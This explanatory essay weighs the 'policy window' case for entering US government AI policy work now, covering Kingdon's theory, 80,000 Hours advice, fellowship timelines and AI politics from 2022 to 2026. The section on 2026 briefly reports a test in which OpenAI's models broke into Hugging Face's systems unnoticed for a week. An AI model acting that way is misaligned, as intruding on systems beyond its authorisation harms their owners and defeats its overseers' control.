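# The "policy window" argument for taking a government AI policy job now

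## What is a policy window, and who says it makes government AI jobs urgent?

The "policy window" argument is career advice for people worried about what powerful AI will do to the world. Its proponents think governments change course mainly in short, rare periods when a problem has people's attention, someone has a workable proposal ready and the politics are favourable. They also think powerful AI may arrive before many more of these periods occur. They therefore advise anyone who wants to influence how a government handles AI to get a job there soon and be in place for the next one, instead of spending years preparing elsewhere. Most have the US federal government in mind. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work, gives a short version in its 2026 career review *AI policy in the US government*: "Windows of opportunity in policy can open and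 close quickly", and people inside government can act when one opens.

### Kingdon's three streams

The term "policy window" comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* sought to explain why the federal government takes up some issues and not others. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, traces his answer, the multiple streams framework, to an older view of organisations as "organized anarchies", in which people are short of time and unsure what they want. Kingdon divided government activity into three streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the ideas and draft solutions that specialists inside and outside government work on, often for years and whether or not anyone has asked for them. The political stream covers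 elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

Most of the time the streams run separately. A policy window is a short opportunity to join them, a step Kingdon called coupling. In an invented example, criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital network, and the attack gets heavy news coverage (problem). A Senate aide has a bill on reporting AI incidents that companies and agencies have already scrutinized (policy). A committee chair facing re-election wants to be seen acting (politics). If any of the three is missing, the opportunity probably passes.

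Kingdon called the people who do this joining policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and resources into a proposal they favour, and when a window opens they persuade officials that it solves the problem of the day. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) stresses that this work has to start early, because officials' attention jumps from issue to issue while a proposal for major change can take years or decades to become acceptable to the people who matter. He quotes Kingdon as saying that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". That is a good reason to get into position early, but it also means that a newcomer who goes to Washington because a window is already open has probably come too late to write the proposal, and will be most useful to a team that already has one.

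How much one person can do depends on the size of the policy setting. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in federal politics to surfers waiting for a big wave, who need skill to ride it but can't create it. Cairney collects later studies in which individuals had more control, mostly in small settings such as a Canadian town's $100,000 emergency planning budget or London's road congestion charge. National AI policy seems closer to the federal politics Kingdon described, though a single agency office or subcommittee may be small enough for one well-placed person to matter.

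Even well-prepared people usually miss policy windows. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone has the chance to use them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly warns that when governments manage their agendas badly, windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

### Windows that keep to a calendar

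Kingdon thought many policy windows were predictable, though the career advice makes them sound random. The predictable ones open on schedule, with elections, with budgets, or when a law comes up for renewal and Congress has to pass something. Others open without warning, after a plane crash or a freak election result, which political scientists call a focusing event. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) quotes Kingdon calling open windows "small and scarce" but also calling it "a grave mistake" to regard the process as essentially random.

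Howlett derived four types of policy window from Kingdon's book and looked for them in Canada, using mentions of six issues in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, the nuclear industry, Indigenous affairs, the constitution, drug abuse and capital punishment. Howlett compared these mentions with press coverage, crime and unemployment rates, and the dates of elections, budgets and other scheduled events.

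| Type of window | What opens it | What Howlett found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Scheduled events such as elections and budgets | Signs of it for all six issues |
| Spillover | A related issue already has attention | A strong link between Indigenous affairs and the constitution, a weak one between acid rain and nuclear power |
| Discretionary | A politician picks up a matter of public concern | Occasional; press coverage of capital punishment ran two months ahead of parliament |
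| Random | An accident or crisis | No evidence |

The result is suggestive, but Howlett warns against relying too heavily on six cases. The correlations with budgets, government conferences and the speeches that open parliamentary sessions were all below 0.3. The pattern around elections was clearer, with more mentions of the six issues in the run-up and just afterwards. The failure to find random windows is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Howlett tested whether each series had a regular rhythm, and all six did, but an issue can follow a rhythm for years and still jump after a disaster. The period included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the test did not isolate the months that followed them. The study also measured mentions in parliament, which do not necessarily lead to laws.

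Still, the distinction matters for anyone timing a career. U.S. House elections happen every two years and Congress works on spending bills every year, so a person who misses one of these chances knows roughly when the next will come, but can't plan for a crisis in the same way.

### What the theory was built for

Kingdon set out to explain how issues get onto the agenda. Other scholars later extended his framework to cover the further steps of passing a law and getting an agency to carry it out. An issue can get onto the agenda without leading to a workable policy. Cairney describes a window in British politics for "prevention", the idea that public services should step in early instead of reacting to trouble. Support was high, but the politicians never worked out in detail what they would do, and the solution was too vague to put into practice.

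Academics have also complained for years about how loosely their colleagues use the theory. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the main later summaries of the framework. Only 334, about one in ten, had abstracts stating that they applied it. According to a 2016 review that DeLeo and colleagues quote, analysts who apply the framework use the same words but "do not all share the same definition of concepts". Cairney concludes that most scholars use the framework superficially, and that its weakness is the flexible metaphor that made it popular. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, worry that people mistake the metaphor for a model, which makes it harder to build testable theories.

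If specialists do not agree on how to define or measure a policy window, a software engineer deciding whether to quit their job has little hope of telling whether one is open. Windows are easy to see once a law has passed. Kingdon's framework gives a reason to be ready for one but does not predict when it will open, so an adviser who says that a window is open now, or will be next year, is making a political forecast that needs its own evidence.

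### From "prepare" to "now"

The argument for urgency is older than ChatGPT. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Brundage wrote for 80,000 Hours while a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave three reasons why the world needed answers on AI policy "urgently": solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions were easier to settle before interests and opinions hardened, and nobody could rule out surprisingly sudden advances in AI. The guide had just come out on 6 June 2017, when Wiblin (2017) introduced a podcast interview about it in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

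At that point, the urgent work was mostly research. Brundage thought there were too few good proposals to justify much advocacy yet, and was unsure which part of government would turn out to matter. He advised people who wanted to put policy into practice to build career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more effective later), aim for steadily more senior posts, and take opportunities as they arose.

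The word "window" entered the argument a few months later, when Carrick Flynn, who had been recruiting for the same institute, published career advice that the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* entry dates to 27 September 2017. Flynn thought there might be "a very narrow window of time" in which a large and sophisticated mobilisation of talent would be necessary. Flynn meant the time between researchers working out which policies would help and powerful AI arriving. Unlike Kingdon's policy window, it had little to do with public attention or the politics of the moment. Flynn thought that work on putting policy into effect was mostly stalled, that only three or four recommendations to governments looked safe, and that most people, even very talented ones, would struggle to contribute directly in the near term. Flynn advised them to use the time to gain skills and get into influential positions,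 especially in the US federal government, so that they could move fast later. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

Two years later came 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), first published under a title about "building expertise". In the version that 80,000 Hours revised in July 2023, the case has four parts:

- The US government is powerful and will probably play a large role in how advanced AI develops.
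- Individuals inside it can have a lot of influence.
- It is short of people who understand AI.
- Government work leaves good options for later jobs.

None of these is a deadline. The evidence for individual influence is partly anecdotal. Most of the mid-level and senior officials whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could describe having a large positive effect, more often by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a good one, but 80,000 Hours could not vet their stories. The evidence also includes a calculation that divides the government's discretionary budget by the number of political appointees (officials whom an administration chooses, and who usually leave with it), which gives about $425 million a year per appointee. 80,000 Hours treats this as an upper bound because several layers of officials share control of the same money.

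The guide's account of promotion suggests that someone following this path is betting on a long career. On a very simple model, a federal employee in Washington can expect to spend 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of career officials, and 80,000 Hours guessed that its readers would do somewhat better. Timing matters mainly through path dependence, meaning that early choices constrain later ones. The most valuable contribution may be to spot a bad early choice before it becomes obvious, because once it is obvious it is often too late to fix.

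In August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved AI governance and policy to the top of the organisation's list of career paths, swapping its place with technical research on AI safety. 80,000 Hours gave nine reasons, but only one was directly about timing: the number of jobs was rising sharply and governments seemed more willing to act than they had a few years before, so it wanted more people to get involved "now vs before". Several recent government actions supported this view: the European Union had passed its AI Act, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, governments had held AI summits, and there were new limits on exporting AI chips. The other reasons didn't depend on this recent activity. For instance, companies were lobbying against regulation, and even a technical breakthrough in safety would need rules to make sure that everyone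 used it. The recommendation also covered policy jobs at AI companies, not only jobs in government.

Readiness to act is much closer to what Kingdon meant by a policy window than anything in the 2017 advice. It is also a reason that can stop applying, since the political interest of 2023 and 2024 did not last in the same form.

In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage is far more impatient than before, telling people who can help improve AI governance to do it "now or in the next few months" and not to plan for an impact several years away. Brundage gives a target of comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025, and admits that the effort was well behind after a year of lost time. This is the most urgent version of the advice, and it is hard to follow in a government career, where the first few months may be spent on applications. It suits people who already have relevant expertise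 or a relevant job much better than it suits students.

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published *The US AI policy landscape*, a longer guide to which institutions to aim for. The 2026 career review lists the fast-closing window first among the advantages of working in government.

### The Horizon Fellowship

Many people who take the advice but lack political connections start with a placement fellowship, which pays and trains them to work in a policy office for a year or two. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs one of the main fellowships for AI. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, according to its early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

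Placements are full-time and last one to two years, and applicants need no policy experience. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post promoting the scheme, mentions ten weeks of remote, part-time training. For the 2026 intake, training ran from January to March, and matching and placement continued into the summer. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and smaller sums for training and relocation. Past fellows have gone to the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment.

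Horizon also runs a part-time, mostly remote Career Accelerator. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), the program is for people who cannot or do not want to take a full-time placement yet, including professionals who need support through a career change lasting three to twelve months.

Horizon makes its case without claiming that a policy window is closing. In its 2026 call for applicants, reposted on the listings site Opportunity Desk, Horizon argues that AI and biotechnology are changing many fields quickly, and that the US government has a critical role in governing them but struggles to find and keep people with the technical knowledge to do so. Its staff advert does say that its programmes "urgently help talent transition into the field", but it gives no forecast to support the word "urgently".

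A shortage of experts is a different reason to enter government from a closing window, though both can lead to the same advice. When experts are scarce, a newcomer can do useful work even if no major bill is moving, and the need fades gradually as others fill the posts. A shortage doesn't imply that next year will be too late. TechCongress offers another route besides Horizon, placing people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices, and the Emerging Tech Policy Careers website publishes guides to jobs and fellowships of this kind.

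## What must be true for the argument to work?

### Three versions of the argument

People who say that a policy window makes government work urgent may be making any of three arguments:

- Open now: a window is open, so anyone who wants to use it should hurry.
- Be in place: nobody can predict when windows will open, so people should already be in position when one does.
- Last windows: powerful AI is near, so the next few windows may be the last that matter.

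If a window is open now, the deadline is the day it closes, and the argument applies only to people who can start quickly. The advice to be in place before one opens has no deadline and was as sound in 2017 as in 2026. But it does imply that every year spent outside government risks missing one, because a window may open and close within that year. The "last windows" argument also has a deadline, but it comes from a forecast about AI rather than from political events.

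In its November 2025 guide to US institutions, 80,000 Hours mainly argues for being in place before a policy window opens. It warns that windows are hard to predict, and that someone who switches to an issue only after one opens "may be too late to make a big impact". It also tells readers to stay flexible, since nobody knows which offices will matter in five years, and to consider early jobs outside AI that teach them how policy works. This advice suggests that 80,000 Hours does not think the decisive window is already open.

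The guide then adds the "last windows" argument, that readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should probably specialise in AI sooner. For them, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress, short or part-time master's degrees instead of law degrees or PhDs, and congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion. But in a footnote, 80,000 Hours says some career capital is usually still worth building unless the reader is highly confident of very short AI timelines. Its example is someone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) is fairly likely by 2027 or earlier.

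Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours uses "window" to mean a longer period. Explaining its 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI, it wrote of a "window of opportunity to influence AGI" before laws and norms are in place. Qureshi (2026), introducing a podcast interview with the organisation's cofounder Benjamin Todd, wrote that the window for influencing the future "could be closing fast" if some researchers' forecasts are right. This meaning is closer to what Flynn meant in 2017 than to Kingdon's short political opening. Such a window could last for years without Congress passing anything, so "the window is closing" doesn't imply that a law is about to pass.

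### Is it better to be inside?

All three arguments assume that a person has more influence in a government job than outside one. The 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours defends this mostly on the grounds that policies need people to implement them. Someone has to get the details right, negotiate between agencies and write language that holds up, and this is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of ideas. Decision makers also defer to agency employees and congressional staff, so fairly junior people can matter. The review uses opioids as a cautionary example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, mainly about prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally produced fentanyl. The case shows that a popular cause and a new law may not be enough, but it's harder to tell whether a few more capable staffers would have changed the outcome.

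There is a decent case for staying outside government. 80,000 Hours illustrates the value of preparation with COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. Those specialists needed years of expertise and good contacts, but not all of them needed to be in government already. New administrations also recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and junior researchers sometimes follow a boss into government.

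Outside influence is erratic, though. The guide quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, as saying that most think tanks would probably fail most of the time if they were judged on getting policy implemented. But new government staff may not have much influence either. 80,000 Hours warns congressional interns that they will probably spend much of their time answering phones. The premise looks right for people who draft bills or run programmes, but doubtful for people in their first year, who might learn more about AI policy at a think tank.

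### Does one more person make a difference?

Congress has very few AI specialists. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, published in Transformer in October, Irwin (2026) reported that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first such staffer, a fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran said that in every other office, the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects. Technical knowledge mostly comes from committee staff, who brief committee members. Personal staff then adapt those briefings to their own member's priorities.

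Irwin was writing about people whom members recruit directly. Fellowships supply some more people. Rutgers University's notice for the 2027 Horizon Fellowship lists House personal offices among the places where past fellows have worked. But Horizon has just over 100 fellows and alumni, spread across agencies, think tanks and Congress, and Congress alone has 535 members' offices.

An office without an AI specialist wouldn't necessarily hire one. The shortage may be of paid posts, in which case another applicant adds little. Horizon's figures fit this reading fairly well. In a call for applicants that Binghamton University reposted, Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and most receive several offers, but Horizon pays their salaries. The offers show that offices want AI expertise when somebody else is paying. If someone turns down a funded place, it probably goes to the next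 applicant on the list, so what a fellow adds to government is the difference between their contribution and that applicant's.

That difference could still be large. 80,000 Hours thinks too few people have both technical and policy expertise, and if the next applicant knows little about AI, the office loses a lot. For a generalist graduate competing with hundreds of others for an entry-level job, the difference is probably small. The choice of office also matters. Moran has introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, so a specialist in Moran's office should have plenty to do, but Irwin notes that Moran does not sit on the committees most relevant to major AI legislation.

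### Getting there in time

Whether a newcomer can use an open window depends on their lead time, meaning how long they need between deciding to enter government and being able to influence a decision there. Suppose someone makes that decision on the day a window opens. If the window lasts D months and their lead time is L months, the share of it they can use is

max(0, D − L) / D

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lead time is 12 months. A newcomer could then use none of a 9-month window and half of a 24-month one. 80,000 Hours gives examples of much shorter windows. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the 9/11 attacks, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. The formula also overstates how much of a window latecomers can use, because people seldom notice a window on its first day and officials in a hurry tend to pick from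 proposals that already exist.

A different calculation applies to someone who already has a post. If windows open at random, once every m years on average, the chance that at least one opens during T years in post is

1 − e^(−T/m)

If a window opens every three years on average, again only as an illustration, a person who stays for two years has about a 49% chance of being there for one. The chance is about 28% for one year and 74% for four. A Horizon fellow's first term lasts only six months or a year, so it will often pass without a window. That matters less if fellows stay on, and Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles.

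The random model suits crises better than elections and budgets, which happen on known dates. It also counts the windows a person encounters whether or not anyone uses them, and Cairney and Zahariadis warned that most close unused.

For people without experience, a lead time of about a year is realistic. The listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship* gives an application deadline of 28 August 2025 and a start in summer 2026, so fellows start work roughly nine to twelve months after the deadline and can only begin to build influence then.

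Missing Horizon's deadline adds another year. Applications for posts starting in summer 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, just before the appeals that appeared in September. If Horizon keeps to the same calendar, a reader moved by one of those appeals will apply in August 2027 and start in summer 2028, nearly two years after deciding to go. Applications had also closed for Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator, on 21 June, and for GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, a research programme for people entering US AI policy, on 12 July.

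Some routes are quicker. In *How I got an entry-level role in Congress*, an anonymous staffer reports having a first interview the day after applying to an office and receiving an offer about a week after applying. But the staffer had already interned in Congress and had spent about 20 hours a week job-hunting for three months, and says other offices take weeks or months to reply. The Senate Employment Office (2023) tells applicants to expect two or three interviews, with each office setting its own timetable. The government also has a recruitment scheme, the US Tech Force. According to Euronews (2025), officials announced it in December 2025 and wanted about 1,000 technologists for a pilot starting the following spring. Its main purpose is to modernise the government, so many of its recruits may never work on AI policy.

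Horizon's fastest route is for people who are already prepared. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a scheme that places people in executive branch offices "as soon as possible" to work on AI security. Applicants typically need at least two to six years of relevant experience, and Horizon prefers those who hold or have held a security clearance because they can start much sooner. Applications closed on 22 July 2026.

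Getting a job is only part of the lead time. Todd said in the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that people can get into policy and government roles "in just a couple of months", even without a background in AI. That may be true of getting hired, but 80,000 Hours estimates in its 2025 guide that a strong performer in Congress might take two to three years to go from intern to an influential policy role, which it calls fast. Agency applicants often wait months to hear back, and a clearance for a White House job can take more than a year. An open window is therefore a poor reason for most newcomers to apply, though it is a much better one for a cybersecurity expert with a clearance or someone who already works on a relevant committee.

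### Whose party is in power?

A person who is in government when a window opens may still have little influence if their party is out of power. Congressional staff almost always work for one party, and switching later is rare. The majority chooses committee chairs and decides which bills come up for a vote. It also hires most of the committee staff, who hold much of the technical knowledge. Irwin noted before the November 2026 midterm elections that if Republicans lost the House, Democrats would select the few AI experts in Congress. Political appointees face the same risk at each presidential election.

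If a staffer's party has a 50% chance of being in charge when a window opens, the 49% chance in the example above falls to roughly a quarter. People can also limit their options before they apply. 80,000 Hours warns that associations with one party, including donations, effectively restrict a person to that party for many roles, and may exclude them from political appointments while the other party holds the presidency.

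Civil servants are the main answer to this objection, because they stay when administrations change. But they often take a long time to reach senior posts, so 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy. The routes that offer quicker promotion tend to depend on elections. A newcomer who takes a staff job with the minority party in Congress, for example, is betting partly on the next election. 80,000 Hours still thinks this can be worthwhile for the experience, and the staffer may be well placed if the majority changes.

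### Go now, or become more useful first?

The remaining premise is that waiting would not make a person much more influential. If a few years of preparation made someone ten times as useful, missing a window or two might be worth it. *The career and the community* (2019) is a blog post on career choice in effective altruism, the movement from which 80,000 Hours comes. It estimates that building up expertise elsewhere would, in many cases, make a new graduate more than ten times as useful, though its author was very uncertain. The post also raises the worry that other people may have filled the jobs in the meantime.

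Todd made the fullest attempt to weigh this against AI timelines in the 80,000 Hours interview, using three scenarios. In the shortest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. In the middle scenario, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the longest, progress stalls, possibly for decades. Some people argue for acting as if the shortest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter more. Todd replied that a student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, while someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

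Todd argued that a person's ability to help rises over time, while the value of each contribution falls as more people start working on AI. He advised aiming for the point where the two effects balance, which for most people is somewhat later than the shortest scenario. Established professionals have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the short scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* gives similar advice. It tells people with some experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people, then apply for jobs. It tells beginners to look for an entry-level job or fellowship, or otherwise spend one to three years preparing.

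The earlier formula shows how much the argument depends on the timeline. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that windows open every three years on average, that entering government takes one year, and that windows stop mattering once powerful AI arrives. One person applies immediately, while another takes a two-year master's degree first.

| Powerful AI arrives in | Chance of meeting a window if applying now | Chance after the degree | How many times more useful the degree must make them |
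|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 63% | 28% | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 95% | 90% | 1.05 |

Almost any worthwhile degree passes this test if ten years are left, but with four years left it would have to more than double the person's usefulness. If each additional window is worth as much as the first, the degree would have to multiply their usefulness by about 1.3 with ten years left and about 3 with four.

More readers could now reasonably think they fall under the exception in the 80,000 Hours guide's footnote than when it was published. In November 2025, AGI by 2027 meant AGI within about two years. In December 2026, the same test would mean AGI by the end of 2028. Todd cited a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that companies would automate AI research by then, though automated research is not the same as AGI.

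Taking a policy job now can also be a way to prepare for a more influential one later. Todd's example of a highly influential person spent ten years working their way up in government, so they built their career capital by entering early. Someone who wants to influence Congress often prepares by taking a junior job there. The harder decision is between that job and several years at an AI company or in graduate school, which may teach them more about the technology but less about how a bill becomes law.

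## What happened to the windows, and to the people who entered, from 2022 to 2026?

Some of these assumptions can now be checked against events. In the four years after ChatGPT came out, politicians in Washington took up AI safety, largely dropped it, and then took it up again.

### The first opening

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed-door forums where senators heard from company heads, researchers and critics of the industry, but no major law followed. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. To help carry it out, the administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, a small team inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

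The order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. A newcomer needs about a year to get into government, so someone who decided to enter that day would have just missed the drafting but arrived in time to help carry the order out. There was plenty of that work. By October 2024, according to Lawfare, the White House had reported hiring 250 AI practitioners in a "talent surge" and planned to hire more than 500 in the year to September 2025.

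Someone who took the order itself as the signal to apply would have done much worse, with less than three months before President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025.

The change of mood was obvious at the AI summit in Paris that February. Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and Axios (2025) noted that the institute's staff had not been invited. Fifteen months earlier, Britain had hosted the first meeting in the series as an "AI Safety Summit". Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* uses the two summits to show how sharply political interest rises and falls. One suggestion from Whittlestone, who works at a think tank, is to use the low periods to draft rules that have no chance yet, so that they are ready if an AI accident or a startling new capability revives interest.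 This advice fits Kingdon's theory, and following it doesn't require a government job.

### What moved while Congress was stuck

California and New York passed their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Supporters of faster AI development tried to get the federal government to override such laws (preemption). The AI policy writer Leicht (2026) describes in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* how they failed in Congress, including with a last-minute attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill in autumn 2025. They then got an executive order from Trump, but experts dispute its legality.

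This complicates advice that steers people towards Washington. In 2025, an aide to the right state legislator probably had a better chance of shaping a law on advanced AI than almost anyone working in Congress.

But congressional staff who opposed preemption also had work to do, even though no window for safety legislation was open. Leicht thinks a single influential legislator can easily block a measure that others try to attach to a bigger bill. Counting only the windows that open while a person is in the job leaves out this defensive work, so it probably understates the job's value.

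### The second opening

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Activity in Washington picked up over the next few months. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill. The bill would preempt state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

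The executive branch moved faster. Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the measure "slimmed-down". Then the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the ban by the end of June, once Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plans (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). The US government has seldom acted so forcefully against an AI developer, and the episode began and ended within a month. People who argue that anyone hoping to use a window must already be in place can cite it as a good example.

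The nearest thing to a focusing event was a test that went wrong, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not notice for about a week. In mid-September, seven Democrats and three Republicans cited the breach in a letter asking House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, and pointed to dozens of existing bipartisan bills (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026).

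A week earlier, OpenAI had published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement by its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026). Lehane wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, and promised support for state bills until Congress acted. The statement mixes the same two meanings of "window" as the career advice does. In the title it means a political opening, and elsewhere it means the time left before AI outgrows the institutions that govern it.

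OpenAI has a stake in what the rules say, and Lehane wants them to cover only the handful of companies with the most capable models. But a company asking for binding rules on itself is better evidence that the mood has changed than another appeal from an advocacy group. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support.

In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and there were proposals in September 2026, but the political conditions for acting on them were missing. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in the same week as the letter. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, but Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes and sent members home until after the midterms. By late September, the only AI measure that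 Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and the leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord, under which the companies would do what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by 31 January 2027. That leaves about eight weeks to work on the standards, so a person applying for a government job in December will not be hired in time to take part.

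Then, on 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, puts them on at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, argues that the result upends Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

### How Leicht's forecast has done

Leicht's January 2026 essay is more useful here than most career advice about policy windows because it predicts, with dates, when Congress would be able to act on AI.

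| Forecast in January 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Congress stays deadlocked on AI until the midterms | Right |
| Little else happens in AI policy before then | Wrong about the executive branch |
| The midterms do not settle what voters want on AI | Looks right |
| A brief window opens soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027 | Too early to judge |
| It closes as the presidential primary season begins, around late 2027 | Too early to judge |

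Leicht correctly predicted the deadlock, but the essay's reasons for it only partly match what happened. The essay attributes the deadlock mainly to the Democrats' incentive to wait for the next Congress, when they could expect a better deal and more of the credit. By September, some Democrats were asking to stay in session and legislate. That request may have been as much about campaigning as legislating, but it was the Republican Speaker who ended the session early.

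Leicht's larger error was about the executive branch. Leicht expected "not much else" beyond deadlock and court fights over Trump's preemption order, but the administration set up a voluntary review scheme, temporarily forced two models off the market and negotiated an accord with the industry. For a person choosing between a congressional office and an agency, this error matters more than anything Leicht got right, because most of the government's action on AI in 2026 came from the executive branch.

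Mesa attributes the Democratic wave in the midterms to the war with Iran, persistently high prices and a president out of touch with voters. If so, the result is little evidence of what the public thinks about AI, though advocates on every side of the AI debate had hoped it would prove that voters agreed with them.

The 2027 window matters most for careers. Leicht argues that bargaining can start then because far fewer members of Congress will be content to have done nothing on AI once the campaign is over. There are early signs of this. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that two days after the vote, the industry coalition Chamber of Progress was calling on the new Congress to set such standards. Representative Moran's search for a dedicated AI staffer is another sign.

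There are also reasons for doubt. Most bills effectively need 60 votes in the Senate, so 54 Democrats would need at least six Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a bipartisan bill, because a veto would hurt Vance's chances of becoming president, but that was before the "hoax" post. Leicht also thought a deal would probably include broad preemption. If the Democrats now refuse to offer it, Republicans have less reason to agree to the rest. Trahan's name on the June draft suggests at least some Democrats would still trade it for something.

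If the window did open on Leicht's schedule, it would last less than a year. Horizon fellows who start in summer 2027 would have only a few months of it, and the next intake would miss it. Leicht's advice for using the window also favours people who are already there. Legislators will arrive with priorities such as child safety or jobs and won't drop them for a plan on advanced AI, so the useful work is to find the best version of what each already wants. That is much easier for an aide who has spent a year or two in the office.

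### What happened to the safety institute's staff

People who joined the government during the first opening, in 2023 and 2024, were easy to fire in 2025 because new civil servants have much less job protection than their colleagues during a probation period. On the first day of the new administration, the government's personnel office issued a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing people on probation. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that virtually everyone at the institute was on probation, so the memo could have ended it.

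For a few weeks, most observers expected that. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. The next day, Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for". Lawfare reported 497 planned dismissals at NIST.

NIST ended up firing 73 people on 3 March, about a seventh of that number. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) points out that NIST went ahead even though a federal court had just ruled that the personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. But the threat to the institute, in Ball's words, "did not come to fruition". Someone who turned down a job there in February because of the headlines would have been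 reacting to a forecast that proved wrong within two weeks.

The institute also kept its main job. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). MacKenzie welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

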